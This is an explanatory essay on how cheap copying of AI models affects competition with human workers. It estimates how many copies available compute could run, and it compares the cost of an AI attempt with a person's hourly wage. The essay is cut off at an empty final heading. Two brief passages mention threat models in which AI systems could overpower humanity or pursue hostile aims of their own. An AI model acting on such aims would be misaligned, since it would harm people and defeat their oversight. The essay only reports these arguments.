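# How cheap copying of AI systems changes competition between people and AI

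## What copying an AI system means and what the claim says

AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on trained models. A trained model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and encode the model's skills. Anyone with the file and suitable machines can run many copies at once. A trained person can't be copied this way, takes about twenty years to raise and educate, and then does one job at a time. Some economists and AI researchers conclude from this difference that copyable AI systems, if they are fast and capable enough, could outcompete people for work, then for income and resources, and finally for power.

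The economist Hanson (1994) discussed the idea before the technology existed, in an essay called *If Uploads Come First*. The essay is about brain emulations, which are hypothetical computer copies of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. Hanson argued that such copies would be ready to work at once, so their number could grow as fast as factories made hardware. Three decades later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described a model that could run as millions of instances on the machines that had trained it. Each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world slowed it down.

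### The file and the machines that run it

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because it is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. The model's public description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion of them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded the release on 27 July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download, which would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. Seven providers were already selling access to the model through one online marketplace, and nobody except Moonshot had to train anything to do so.

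Running a model, which engineers call inference, takes much more hardware than storing it, because the weights must be held in the fast memory of specialised chips. The chip maker AMD (2026) loaded Kimi K3 onto a single machine with eight of its processors, where the weights took up about 205 gigabytes of memory on each. AMD estimates that a session of a million tokens (pieces of text, together about 750,000 English words) would add about 15 gigabytes per processor. A second session of that length would add only another 15 gigabytes per processor, and a short one far less, because it uses the weights already in memory. So a "copy" of an AI system usually means one running session, also called an instance, and many copies share one set of weights on one machine.

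Sharing saves time as well as memory. To produce each token, the chips must move weights from memory to their processing units, and one transfer can serve several hundred users. The research group Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running an earlier Kimi model. Total output rose until about 870 sessions shared the rack. Beyond that point, the chips had no spare computing capacity, so each extra session slowed the others. These figures were for short requests, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. With 25,000 tokens in, which is closer to what a coding agent handles, the turning point fell to 130 sessions. Adding a copy therefore costs very little while the rack has room, but once the rack is full, the next copy requires buying another rack.

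An AI system's skill can be copied for free, but the chips, memory and electricity needed to run it cannot. Compute, the field's term for hardware and time on it, therefore limits how much the copies can do. Sotala (2012) wrote in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) similarly wrote in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software is easy to reproduce "provided computer hardware is available".

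"Unlimited copying" of an AI system can only mean copying up to the limit of available computing power, and that limit is a serious constraint. By Epoch AI's figures, one data centre that serves Anthropic has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. Nvidia now advertises its hardware by the number of AI agents it can run at once per megawatt. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for inference was growing 3.4 times a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the past year's capacity growth higher for agent work, at 4.6 times. Even this fast growth may not keep up with the number of copies people want to run.

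Copying a model can also require permission. Kimi K3's licence requires any large business that hosts models for others to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot first. The leading American companies mostly keep their best weights private and rent out sessions, so they decide whether to make another copy.

### A cost paid once and a cost paid by the hour

Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's weights, using enormous amounts of text and practice tasks, until its output is good. A developer does it once per model. Developing a model costs much more than the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, producing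 training data, and models that were never released. Staff are another large expense, at 29 to 49% of development cost in an older Epoch AI study of models such as GPT-4.

None of that spending recurs when someone starts another copy. The cost of an hour of a copy's work is

cost per hour = F / H + c

where F is the development bill, H is the number of hours that all the copies work between them, and c is the marginal cost, the hardware time and electricity for one more hour of one more copy.

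Suppose F is $5 billion. If the copies work a billion hours in total, which is what half a million full-time employees work in a year, development adds $5 to the cost of each hour. At ten billion hours it adds 50 cents. Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising a child to eighteen in the United States. Over a forty-year career of 2,000 hours a year, that is about $3 an hour, however many people a country raises. So at a billion hours, preparing the copies costs more per hour of work than raising a person. It costs less only if the copies work enough additional hours, and the developer has to reach that volume before a better model displaces this one.

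The marginal cost c does not shrink in this way. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that developers pay for inference with every use and cannot spread that cost as they spread the cost of training, though the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly over time. In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference compute and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's compute that year was split about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

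### What copying gives AI that people lack

Suppose a model can do some job as well as a good employee. The most obvious gain from copying it is time. If the hardware is available, the copy is ready in minutes, whereas a new human worker takes nine months of gestation and then, as Sotala puts it, close to two or even three decades.

The employer can also choose which worker to copy. A firm with one outstanding human engineer has to fill its other posts with whoever applies. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes making hundreds of copies of a person, having each try a different way of learning a skill, and then keeping and copying the most successful one. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of brain emulations, adds that employers would want little variation among workers but a lot among trainees, since only the best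 trainees would be copied.

Copying can also spread lessons. Sotala imagines a population of minds in which one masters a skill and passes it to all the others. Present models share lessons less directly. Their weights ordinarily stay fixed while they run, so a model loses what it learned in a session when the session ends, unless someone saves it as notes for other sessions or the developer trains a new version on it. If the developer does train a new version, every copy of that version has the lesson.

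An owner can also pause a copy, save its state and resume it later, or delete it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the newest edition can immediately replace a deleted digital mind on the same hardware. Hanson expects most emulated workers to be temporary, made for a short task and ended after it. An employer can therefore adjust its workforce by the hour to match demand. If such minds had experiences, treating them this way would raise serious moral questions, which are Shulman and Bostrom's main subject.

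Hanson reckons that the hardware cost of an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed, so a copy running ten times faster would cost ten times as much per hour and about the same per task. On current machines, extra speed can be much more expensive. In Epoch AI's idealised model of the 72-chip rack, cutting the number of sessions from 870 to 100 makes each one only about 40% faster, so the rack's total output falls by more than four fifths and each token costs six times as much. The figures would differ with other hardware and settings, but running more copies and running them faster both take chips from the same supply. A forecast of millions of copies at 100 times human speed therefore holds only if there is enough compute for both.

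### Why ordinary software did not raise the same worry

Copying a spreadsheet program is as cheap as copying an AI model. Hanson expected sellers of emulated labour to charge well above marginal cost to recover the cost of training, just as software companies do to recover the cost of writing a program.

A copied spreadsheet program and a copied AI system differ in what they do. A spreadsheet carries out the calculation it is given, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate, notice when a figure looks wrong, and answer for the result. More spreadsheets make people who can do those things more valuable, so economists call spreadsheets a complement to those people. The worry about copying is about AI that also decides what to calculate and notices mistakes, which makes it a substitute, an input that replaces the person. The limiting case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which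 could do all economically valuable work given enough compute.

Present systems are some way short of that. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI work on real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to video, with what paid professionals had delivered. The best system, built on Anthropic's Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from a best of 2.5% when the test first came out. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 it tried six newer and older models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Copying can supply almost any quantity of the work a model can already do, but more copies do little for a project the model cannot do.

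### The chain of claims

The argument from cheap copying to human loss has seven links.

1. Many copies can run at once, enough to count beside the human workforce.
2. An hour of a copy's work costs less than an hour of a person's.
3. The number of copies grows faster than the number of people.
4. Copies work together at least as well as people do.
5. Wages therefore fall.
6. Income moves to whoever owns the copies and the hardware under them.
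7. People lose bargaining power, and with it perhaps political power or physical safety.

Each step in the argument can be false even if the others are true, so the following sections examine them separately, in this order. Copies might be plentiful but still cost more than a person on the tasks that matter. Copies might be cheap, but wages might hold up because people keep the work that copies make more valuable. Wages might fall, but lower pay need not mean poverty in a country that taxes the owners of the hardware and pays everyone else a share.

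The last link does not depend on all of the earlier ones. Amodei lists economic disruption separately from the danger that AI systems turn out to have hostile aims of their own and the danger that a dictator or a company uses them to seize power. Either of those two dangers could arise before wages fall at all.

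## Estimating how many copies could run

The number of copies that can run at once is the available compute divided by the compute one copy needs. For example, a data centre that can produce a million tokens a second can run 20,000 copies that each use 50 tokens a second.

Comparing copies with people takes one more step. A full-time equivalent is the working time of one full-time employee, usually forty hours a week. A copy can run for all 168 hours of the week, so it supplies as many hours as 4.2 employees:

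full-time equivalents = (compute available / compute per copy) × 168 / 40

The 20,000 copies in the example therefore count as 84,000 full-time equivalents.

Published estimates range from about 7 million to 8 billion copies because the people making them count different hardware and disagree about what one copy needs. Some measure that need in computing operations, others in tokens or memory.

### Counting operations

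In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of a hypothetical AI system could run. He supposed that by about 2036 somebody would train a system able to do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. He adapted his numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the brain as one guide to how much compute such a system would need. Training would take 10^30 operations (single additions or multiplications), and running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second.

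10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^16 seconds is a little over 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of compute again to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky estimated that this would be 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. He made the estimate for an argument about whether AI systems could overpower humanity, but it can be judged separately.

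The 300 million copy-years are a total amount of running time, so the number of copies running at once depends on how quickly the developer uses it. If training took 100 days, the same machines could use all of it in another 100 days by running more than a billion copies at once. Karnofsky also expected the copies to earn money that would buy more hardware, which could take their number into the billions.

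The count depends only on the ratio of the two inputs, and both are guesses, since nobody could measure either in 2022. The 10^14 operations a second is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. Using the central estimate with the same training run lowers the count to 30 million. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions together would give a higher total than his, because they also imply a much larger training run.

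### Counting tokens

By 2025, capable models were in heavy use, so an estimate could start from one company's actual output. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, Epoch AI, 2025) divides the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number of tokens equivalent to a human working day.

They estimated the first number, OpenAI's tokens per day, in two ways. The first was based on computing capacity. They thought OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference, which in practice could perform around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Customers who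 connect their own software to the model might add another 4 trillion, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day, so the estimate is at least plausible.

The human working day is harder to put into tokens. Denain and colleagues first treated a person as a stream of thought running at 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to about 240,000 tokens:

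19 trillion / 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

The estimate depends heavily on that choice. If we used typing speed, say 50 words a minute, instead of thinking speed, the same division would give about 600 million.

Their second method used finished work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has timed how long software tasks take people and then given the same tasks to models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of such tasks needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens:

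19 trillion / 8 million ≈ 2.4 million workers

19 trillion / 0.8 million ≈ 24 million workers

Combining both methods, Denain and colleagues estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They kept both methods because the number of model tokens equivalent to a given amount of human thought varies so much with the job. GPT-5 can translate a text in far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest, but on METR's tasks it used 3 to 33 times as many tokens as the thinking-speed figure implies for a person. The task-based method seems better because it counts completed work, though it covers only software.

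Epoch AI also set the result beside the brain-based method, and here the published comparison contains a slip. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, then 10^25 operations a day can run

10^25 / (86,400 × 10^15) ≈ 116,000 brains

The article rounds this to 100,000 and says it is around 500 times smaller than the token estimate. But the token estimate, 7 million, is only 60 to 70 times as large. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million workers, and the abstract says "tens of millions", so both figures may be left over from an earlier draft.

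Even the corrected ratio overstates the disagreement, because the brain method's 116,000 is a number of minds running around the clock, while the token method's 7 million is a number of eight-hour workdays. In eight-hour workdays, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, one twentieth of the token estimate. Most of the gap comes from one uncertain constant, the number of operations the brain performs per second. Using Karnofsky's 10^14 instead of 10^15 raises the brain method's estimate to 3.5 million, which is half the token estimate and well inside its interval.

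### Counting memory

A year later, the same organisation published an estimate for the whole industry rather than one company. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many sessions could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027. They started from the projected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, because a shortage of it limits how many chips can be made. They converted that supply into the equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiplied by the number of sessions each chip could serve.

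For the most capable models, the answer was as many working hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees supply. Dividing by 4.2 gives the sessions themselves, roughly 33 to 167 million at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model from China, the same chips could run 1.9 billion sessions:

1.9 billion × 168 / 40 ≈ 8 billion full-time equivalents

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion sessions, which assumes that everyone uses cheap models. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers, so this would be nearly 20 sessions for each of them. The chips also can't run anything until they are installed in finished data centres, and construction may lag behind chip production.

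The number of sessions a chip can run can now be measured instead of estimated from theory. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recordings of real coding agents, with up to 200 turns in a session and an average of 27,000 input tokens per request. The testers add sessions until the system misses a speed target. The slowest of the three targets for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 20 tokens a second, with the first token arriving within ten seconds. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 sustained 57.5 agents, compared with 1.4 for an H200, from Nvidia's previous generation.

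If Li and Bye used a figure close to 57.5 sessions per GB300, their 1.9 billion sessions would need about 33 million GB300s. At the reported 61,400 agents per megawatt, those chips would draw 31 gigawatts, excluding cooling and networking. That is 28 times the capacity of the data centre that serves Anthropic, which is 1.1 gigawatts.

An independent calculation by Epoch AI gives a figure close to the benchmark. It modelled the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Running Kimi K2.6, a good open model, on requests of 25,000 tokens, these chips could produce 6 billion tokens a second. That is enough for up to 170 million simultaneous sessions at 35 tokens a second each, or 50 sessions per chip.

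Memory matters because counting operations alone misses much of what has changed. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by operations per second. Using that index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Updating an earlier estimate of the number of copies by operations per second alone would have given little more than half the correct number at the end of that year.

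### A forecast of fewer, faster copies

The estimates so far assume that each copy works at an ordinary pace. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, also accounts for speed. Its supplement, the *Compute Forecast*, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. In hours of human-speed thought, they would equal 50 million copies running at a person's pace, or 210 million full-time equivalents.

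The forecast, whose date is still a year away, needs the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate a tenfold rise takes about two years, so there will probably be enough chips. Chip growth doesn't show whether anyone will have a superintelligent model to run on them, and the forecast also relies on large gains in efficiency late in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published the forecast and that their median dates were later.

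The table converts the estimates to the same unit. The figure for OpenAI is slightly higher than the 7 million above because the machines run seven days a week, while employees work five.

| Estimate | Hardware counted | Copies at once | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | Compute of one future training run, spread over a year | 300 million | 1.3 billion |
| Denain and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | Counted in tokens | 10 million |
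| Li and Bye, 2026, most capable models | AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 | 33 to 167 million | 140 to 700 million |
| Li and Bye, 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same chips | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |
| AI 2027, forecast for the end of 2027 | 6% of one company's compute | 1 million at 50 times human speed | 210 million |

### From hours to finished work

A full-time equivalent measures time, but an hour of a copy's time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. In March 2026, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimated that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees. Because models write so fast, it equated their output of code and documents with that of 68 to 680 million people. This advantage disappears on ordinary desktop software, with its menus and loading times. The best agent at that time completed 72.7%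 of the tasks in a standard test, against 72.4% for people, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. One could reasonably count the same machines as 680 million writers or as fewer than 6.8 million office clerks.

Token counts give a rough check on the estimate of 8 billion. A session running nonstop at 20 tokens a second, the slowest speed in the Artificial Analysis test, produces 12 million tokens a week. GPT-5 needed 4 to 40 million tokens for five days of software tasks. If DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about as many, one session does the work of 0.3 to 3 employees, compared with 4.2 when converting by hours. The 1.9 billion sessions would then replace 0.6 to 5.7 billion software workers. Waiting for a program to finish or for a person to approve something would lower this estimate further, while a newer model that solves the same tasks in fewer tokens would raise it.

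These estimates assume that the copies can do the work. Denain and colleagues said explicitly that their figure of 7 million workers applied only to tasks AI could already handle. If, for illustration, copies could do 30% of the hours worked by America's 100 million knowledge workers and no other work, they could take over at most 30 million full-time equivalents, whether the chips could supply 140 million or 700 million. While models have gaps like this, the number of jobs at stake can be far smaller than the number of workers the chips could supply.

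Not every chip will run agents. Developers use a large share of their compute for research and training, and Epoch AI notes that organizations other than the leading developers hold much of the world's AI compute. To estimate what the new chips might earn, Li and Bye assumed that 20% of the compute would be used for paid inference, which they consider conservative. Applying the same share to their headcount gives 28 to 140 million full-time equivalents on the most capable models, or 1.6 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

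The 20% share could well rise. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic on production systems. But there must also be demand for the agents' work. Li and Bye calculate that at current prices even the 20% share would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold annually. So either prices fall a long way, customers find uses for agents faster than they ever have, or much of the capacity is used for something else.

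Actual use in early 2026 was much smaller than these totals. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 5 billion tokens a second across all providers, including the text that models read. If one token in nine was output, the ratio Epoch AI assumes for Google, the models wrote about 48 trillion tokens a day. By the GPT-5 yardstick, that would be enough for 6 million to 60 million days of software work. However, much of the output was text like search summaries, which nobody would have hired a person to write.

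### Whether long reasoning makes copies scarce

Karnofsky followed Cotra's report in assuming that a human-level system would take far more computing power to train than to run. Developers have since found that models give better answers when they write out pages of reasoning before replying. This weakens the case for huge numbers of copies, because every copy has to do that reasoning each time it answers, whereas training is done once. If human-level work turned out to need a thousand times as much computing power to run as Karnofsky assumed, his estimate of 300 million copies would fall to 300,000.

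TrendForce (2026) reproduces Nvidia figures in which reasoning models produce 10,000 to 30,000 tokens per question, a number growing more than fivefold a year. Capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold. If both rates held, the world's chips could answer slightly fewer questions each year, despite the new hardware.

Longer inputs also leave room for fewer sessions, as on the 72-chip rack. For the 3.4 million Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI's model gives:

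| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Sessions at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | up to 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | up to 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | up to 14 million |

A coding agent can pass through all three rows during one job. Any estimate of how many copies a data centre can run should therefore include how much text each copy must keep in context, since this can change the number fortyfold.

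Growth in model size need not reduce the number of copies a developer can run. By the usual rule of thumb for training, a model's size should grow with the square root of its training compute, so a training run with a hundred times the compute produces a model that needs ten times as much compute per token. To complete that run in the same time, a developer must own a hundred times as much hardware, which can then run ten times as many copies as before.

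The 2025 and 2026 estimates already account for much of the extra compute that capable models need. The task-based count includes the tokens GPT-5 used for reasoning on METR's tasks, and it still came to between 2.4 and 24 million workers at a single company. In Li and Bye's figures, running the most capable models instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro cuts the number of sessions by a factor of 11 to 58, which still leaves tens of millions. The compute each copy needs would have to rise another 14- to 70-fold, with no offsetting improvement in chips or software, to reduce their 140 to 700 million full-time equivalents to 10 million, a tenth of the number of knowledge workers in America. That could happen for the hardest problems, where a developer may choose to use a large part of a data centre for one answer, but it looks unlikely for everyday office and programming work.

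## Comparing the cost of a copy with the cost of a person

In its 2025 article on digital workers, Epoch AI estimated that fixing a bug that would take a software engineer an hour costs $50 to $100 if the engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. The GPT-5 estimate is based on 100,000 to a million output tokens at $10 per million.

On those numbers, the person costs between five and a hundred times as much as GPT-5. But the comparison assumes GPT-5 succeeds every time and nobody has to check the result.

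### The cost of one successful task

An employer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and somebody usually has to find out which is which. If the model keeps trying until an attempt passes the check, the average cost is

cost per good result = (tokens × price + checking) / success rate + cost of missed errors

Take an engineer who costs $75 an hour and a model that uses 500,000 tokens, or $5, per attempt. If half the attempts succeed, the tokens for one good fix cost $10. Now add fifteen minutes of the engineer's time to review each attempt, which costs $18.75:

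($5 + $18.75) / 0.5 = $47.50

The model is still cheaper, but the saving has shrunk from $70 to $27.50, and almost four fifths of the bill is now the engineer's time. The person becomes cheaper again once the success rate drops below

($5 + $18.75) / $75 = 32%

The ends of Epoch AI's ranges give break-even rates of 26% and 45%. Cheaper tokens can't push the rate below 25%, because each review takes a quarter of an hour. At a 25% success rate, the engineer would spend the whole hour reviewing.

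The formula also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance as the first. But a model that fails on a bug may well fail again, so the employer might let it try once and give the failures to the engineer. That costs $5 + $18.75 + 0.5 × $75 = $61.25 on average, which saves only 18%, and the break-even rate is still 32%.

Missed errors can make the model more expensive than the engineer. If one in twenty accepted fixes is wrong, and each wrong one costs $1,000 to correct, that adds $50 per fix and brings the model's total to $97.50. Engineers also make mistakes, and their colleagues often review their work, so a fair comparison adds those costs to the $75.

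The same arithmetic applies to larger jobs. In the Center for AI Safety's test on freelance projects, the best system matched the professional 15.8% of the time, so trying the model first saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than 15.8% of the professional's fee. For a ten-hour job, that is about 95 minutes of the professional's pay. Checking a drawing or an animation may well take less time, so the model could be worth trying even though it fails about five times out of six. An employer who can tell in advance which projects suit the model will do much better, because the relevant success rate is then the one for those projects.

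### Prices in late 2026

OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists Astra, the stronger model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Sol costs $2 and $10, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Sol's output therefore costs the same as GPT-5's did in Epoch AI's example, and Astra's costs four times as much.

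Input can cost more than output on agent work, because an agent rereads its instructions, files and earlier steps each time it continues. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for each output token. It also assumes that 80% of the input is text the provider has recently processed and charges for at a reduced "cached" rate, which for Astra is $0.40 per million. Each million tokens that Astra writes would then cost

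$40 for output + $40 for new input + $8 for cached input = $88

For Sol, the total is $22. If the 100,000 to a million tokens in the debugging example are all output, the two models compare with the $75 engineer as follows, with fifteen minutes of review per attempt:

| Model | Output tokens per attempt | Cost of one attempt | Success rate needed to beat the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 100,000 | $2.20 | 28% |
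| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1 million | $22 | 54% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100,000 | $8.80 | 37% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 million | $88 | Cannot beat the engineer |

The number of tokens matters more here than the choice of model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which would move them towards the cheaper rows. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's previous flagship models had identical list prices, so buyers had to compare how many tokens each one used.

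At 35 tokens a second, a session that never pauses writes 126,000 tokens an hour, which at these prices costs about $11 on Astra and $2.80 on Sol. So the second claim in the chain, that an hour of a copy's work costs less than an hour of a person's, already holds for well-paid office work. How much finished work a copy produces in that hour is much less certain.

### Tasks that are not worth automating

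The formula leaves out the cost of setting up the system. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) studied this cost for computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and a trained vision system could do this check, but would save only about $14,000 a year, less than the system would cost to build and maintain. The paper estimated that only 23% of US wages paid for vision tasks went to tasks that firms would find worthwhile to automate at the costs of the time.

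That estimate depended heavily on each firm paying for its own system. Svanberg and colleagues noted that a shared service would change the result, and general-purpose models now provide one. Astra accepts images, so the bakery could send it photographs and pay by the token. OpenAI spreads the development cost over all its customers. The 23% figure is therefore probably too low for work that a general model can do from a photograph.

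A firm still has to pay for set-up, such as connecting the model to the firm's records and learning where it makes mistakes. If set-up costs $20,000 and each task saves $27.50, as in the debugging example, the firm needs about 730 tasks to recover the money. A large software company might have that many in a week, but a small firm may never have enough, even though the model can do the job.

### How fast prices fall

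To measure how fast AI is getting cheaper, researchers have to hold its ability fixed. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson 2026), a report for Epoch AI, does this using scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. It found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53⁴) remains after a year, roughly a 13-fold drop.

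Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up.

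Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token for a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. That measure doesn't account for the many more tokens that newer reasoning models write per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the price per token by the tokens used to get the cost of a whole benchmark run. It finds that the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year from April 2024 to November 2025.

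Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the fall in cost. They looked at open-weight models, which any provider can host, so competition should keep profit margins thin. The cost of achieving a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves roughly 3, which they attribute to better algorithms. Hardware may contribute slightly more now, as Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

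The evidence is weakest for the kind of work in the debugging example. Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points on a benchmark of real software fixes. Their central estimate was that the price fell 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% interval ran from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price per token for a given level of ability fell about 40% a year. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas the other two studies follow the cheapest ones. Zhu also found that the price of any particular model falls only about 7% a year, so a customer has to switch models to get most of the benefit. Zhu could not establish a decline in the price per completed task, but those data covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's cheapest-route calculation, so they don't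 contradict that calculation.

The studies of the cheapest route seem the better guide for an employer who has a fixed task and is willing to switch. But in the debugging example, even a 13-fold fall in the token cost of each attempt, from $5 to 38 cents, would cut the cost of a good fix by only 19%, from $47.50 to about $38. Halving the review time would save twice as much.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

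Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best-scoring model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, while reaching a given score became 5 to 10 times cheaper. To explain this, they give a hypothetical example in which the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the best available result costs ten times as much as before.

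Many buyers want that better result, or more work done. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. At $50 to $100 an hour, an engineer costs $400 to $800 for an eight-hour day, so the full allowance would add between 38% and 75% to the cost of employing one.

When AI first becomes able to do a task that only people could do last year, it may cost more than a person, though perhaps not for long. Suppose Astra is the first model able to do some job, and each attempt takes a million output tokens and costs $88. If the price then falls at the early rate of 66% a quarter, an attempt costs $30 three months later. With the same engineer and the same review, the model is then cheaper if it succeeds more than 65% of the time.

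### What a copy rents for

The price customers pay for a copy's work can be well above what the copy costs to run. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 sold for about $30 per million output tokens and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 for $4. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost, while about half of what OpenAI charges is gross margin. If so, GPT-5.5 cost about $15 per million output tokens to run.

OpenAI also charges different prices for the same model depending on how quickly the customer wants the answer. According to TrustList, a million output tokens from Astra cost $20 in a batch that can wait, $40 at the standard rate, $80 in fast mode and $120 in the fastest mode, a price that will rise to $240 in March 2027. Faster service costs more to provide, but these tiers also let OpenAI charge more to customers who can't wait.

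When computing power is scarce, the upper limit on price is what the work is worth to the buyer. For a job that a person could also do, the most an employer should pay for one attempt is

success rate × cost of the person − cost of checking

In the debugging example, this limit is 0.5 × $75 − $18.75 = $18.75. At a 90% success rate, it rises to $48.75. If enough employers want the same chips, they will bid the price of an attempt up towards the limit, even if it costs only a dollar or two to run. The copy then saves the employer very little, and most of the gain goes to whoever controls the computing power.

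When computing power is plentiful, sellers undercut one another until the price just covers hardware and electricity. The price can fall lower for a while, because an owner who has already paid for idle chips gains by selling at any price above running expenses, such as electricity. Those expenses could be a small fraction of the full cost. For the $35 billion data centre that serves Anthropic, the capital spread over five years comes to $7 billion a year, while electricity for its 1.1 gigawatts at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $0.8 billion a year.

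### Shortage or glut

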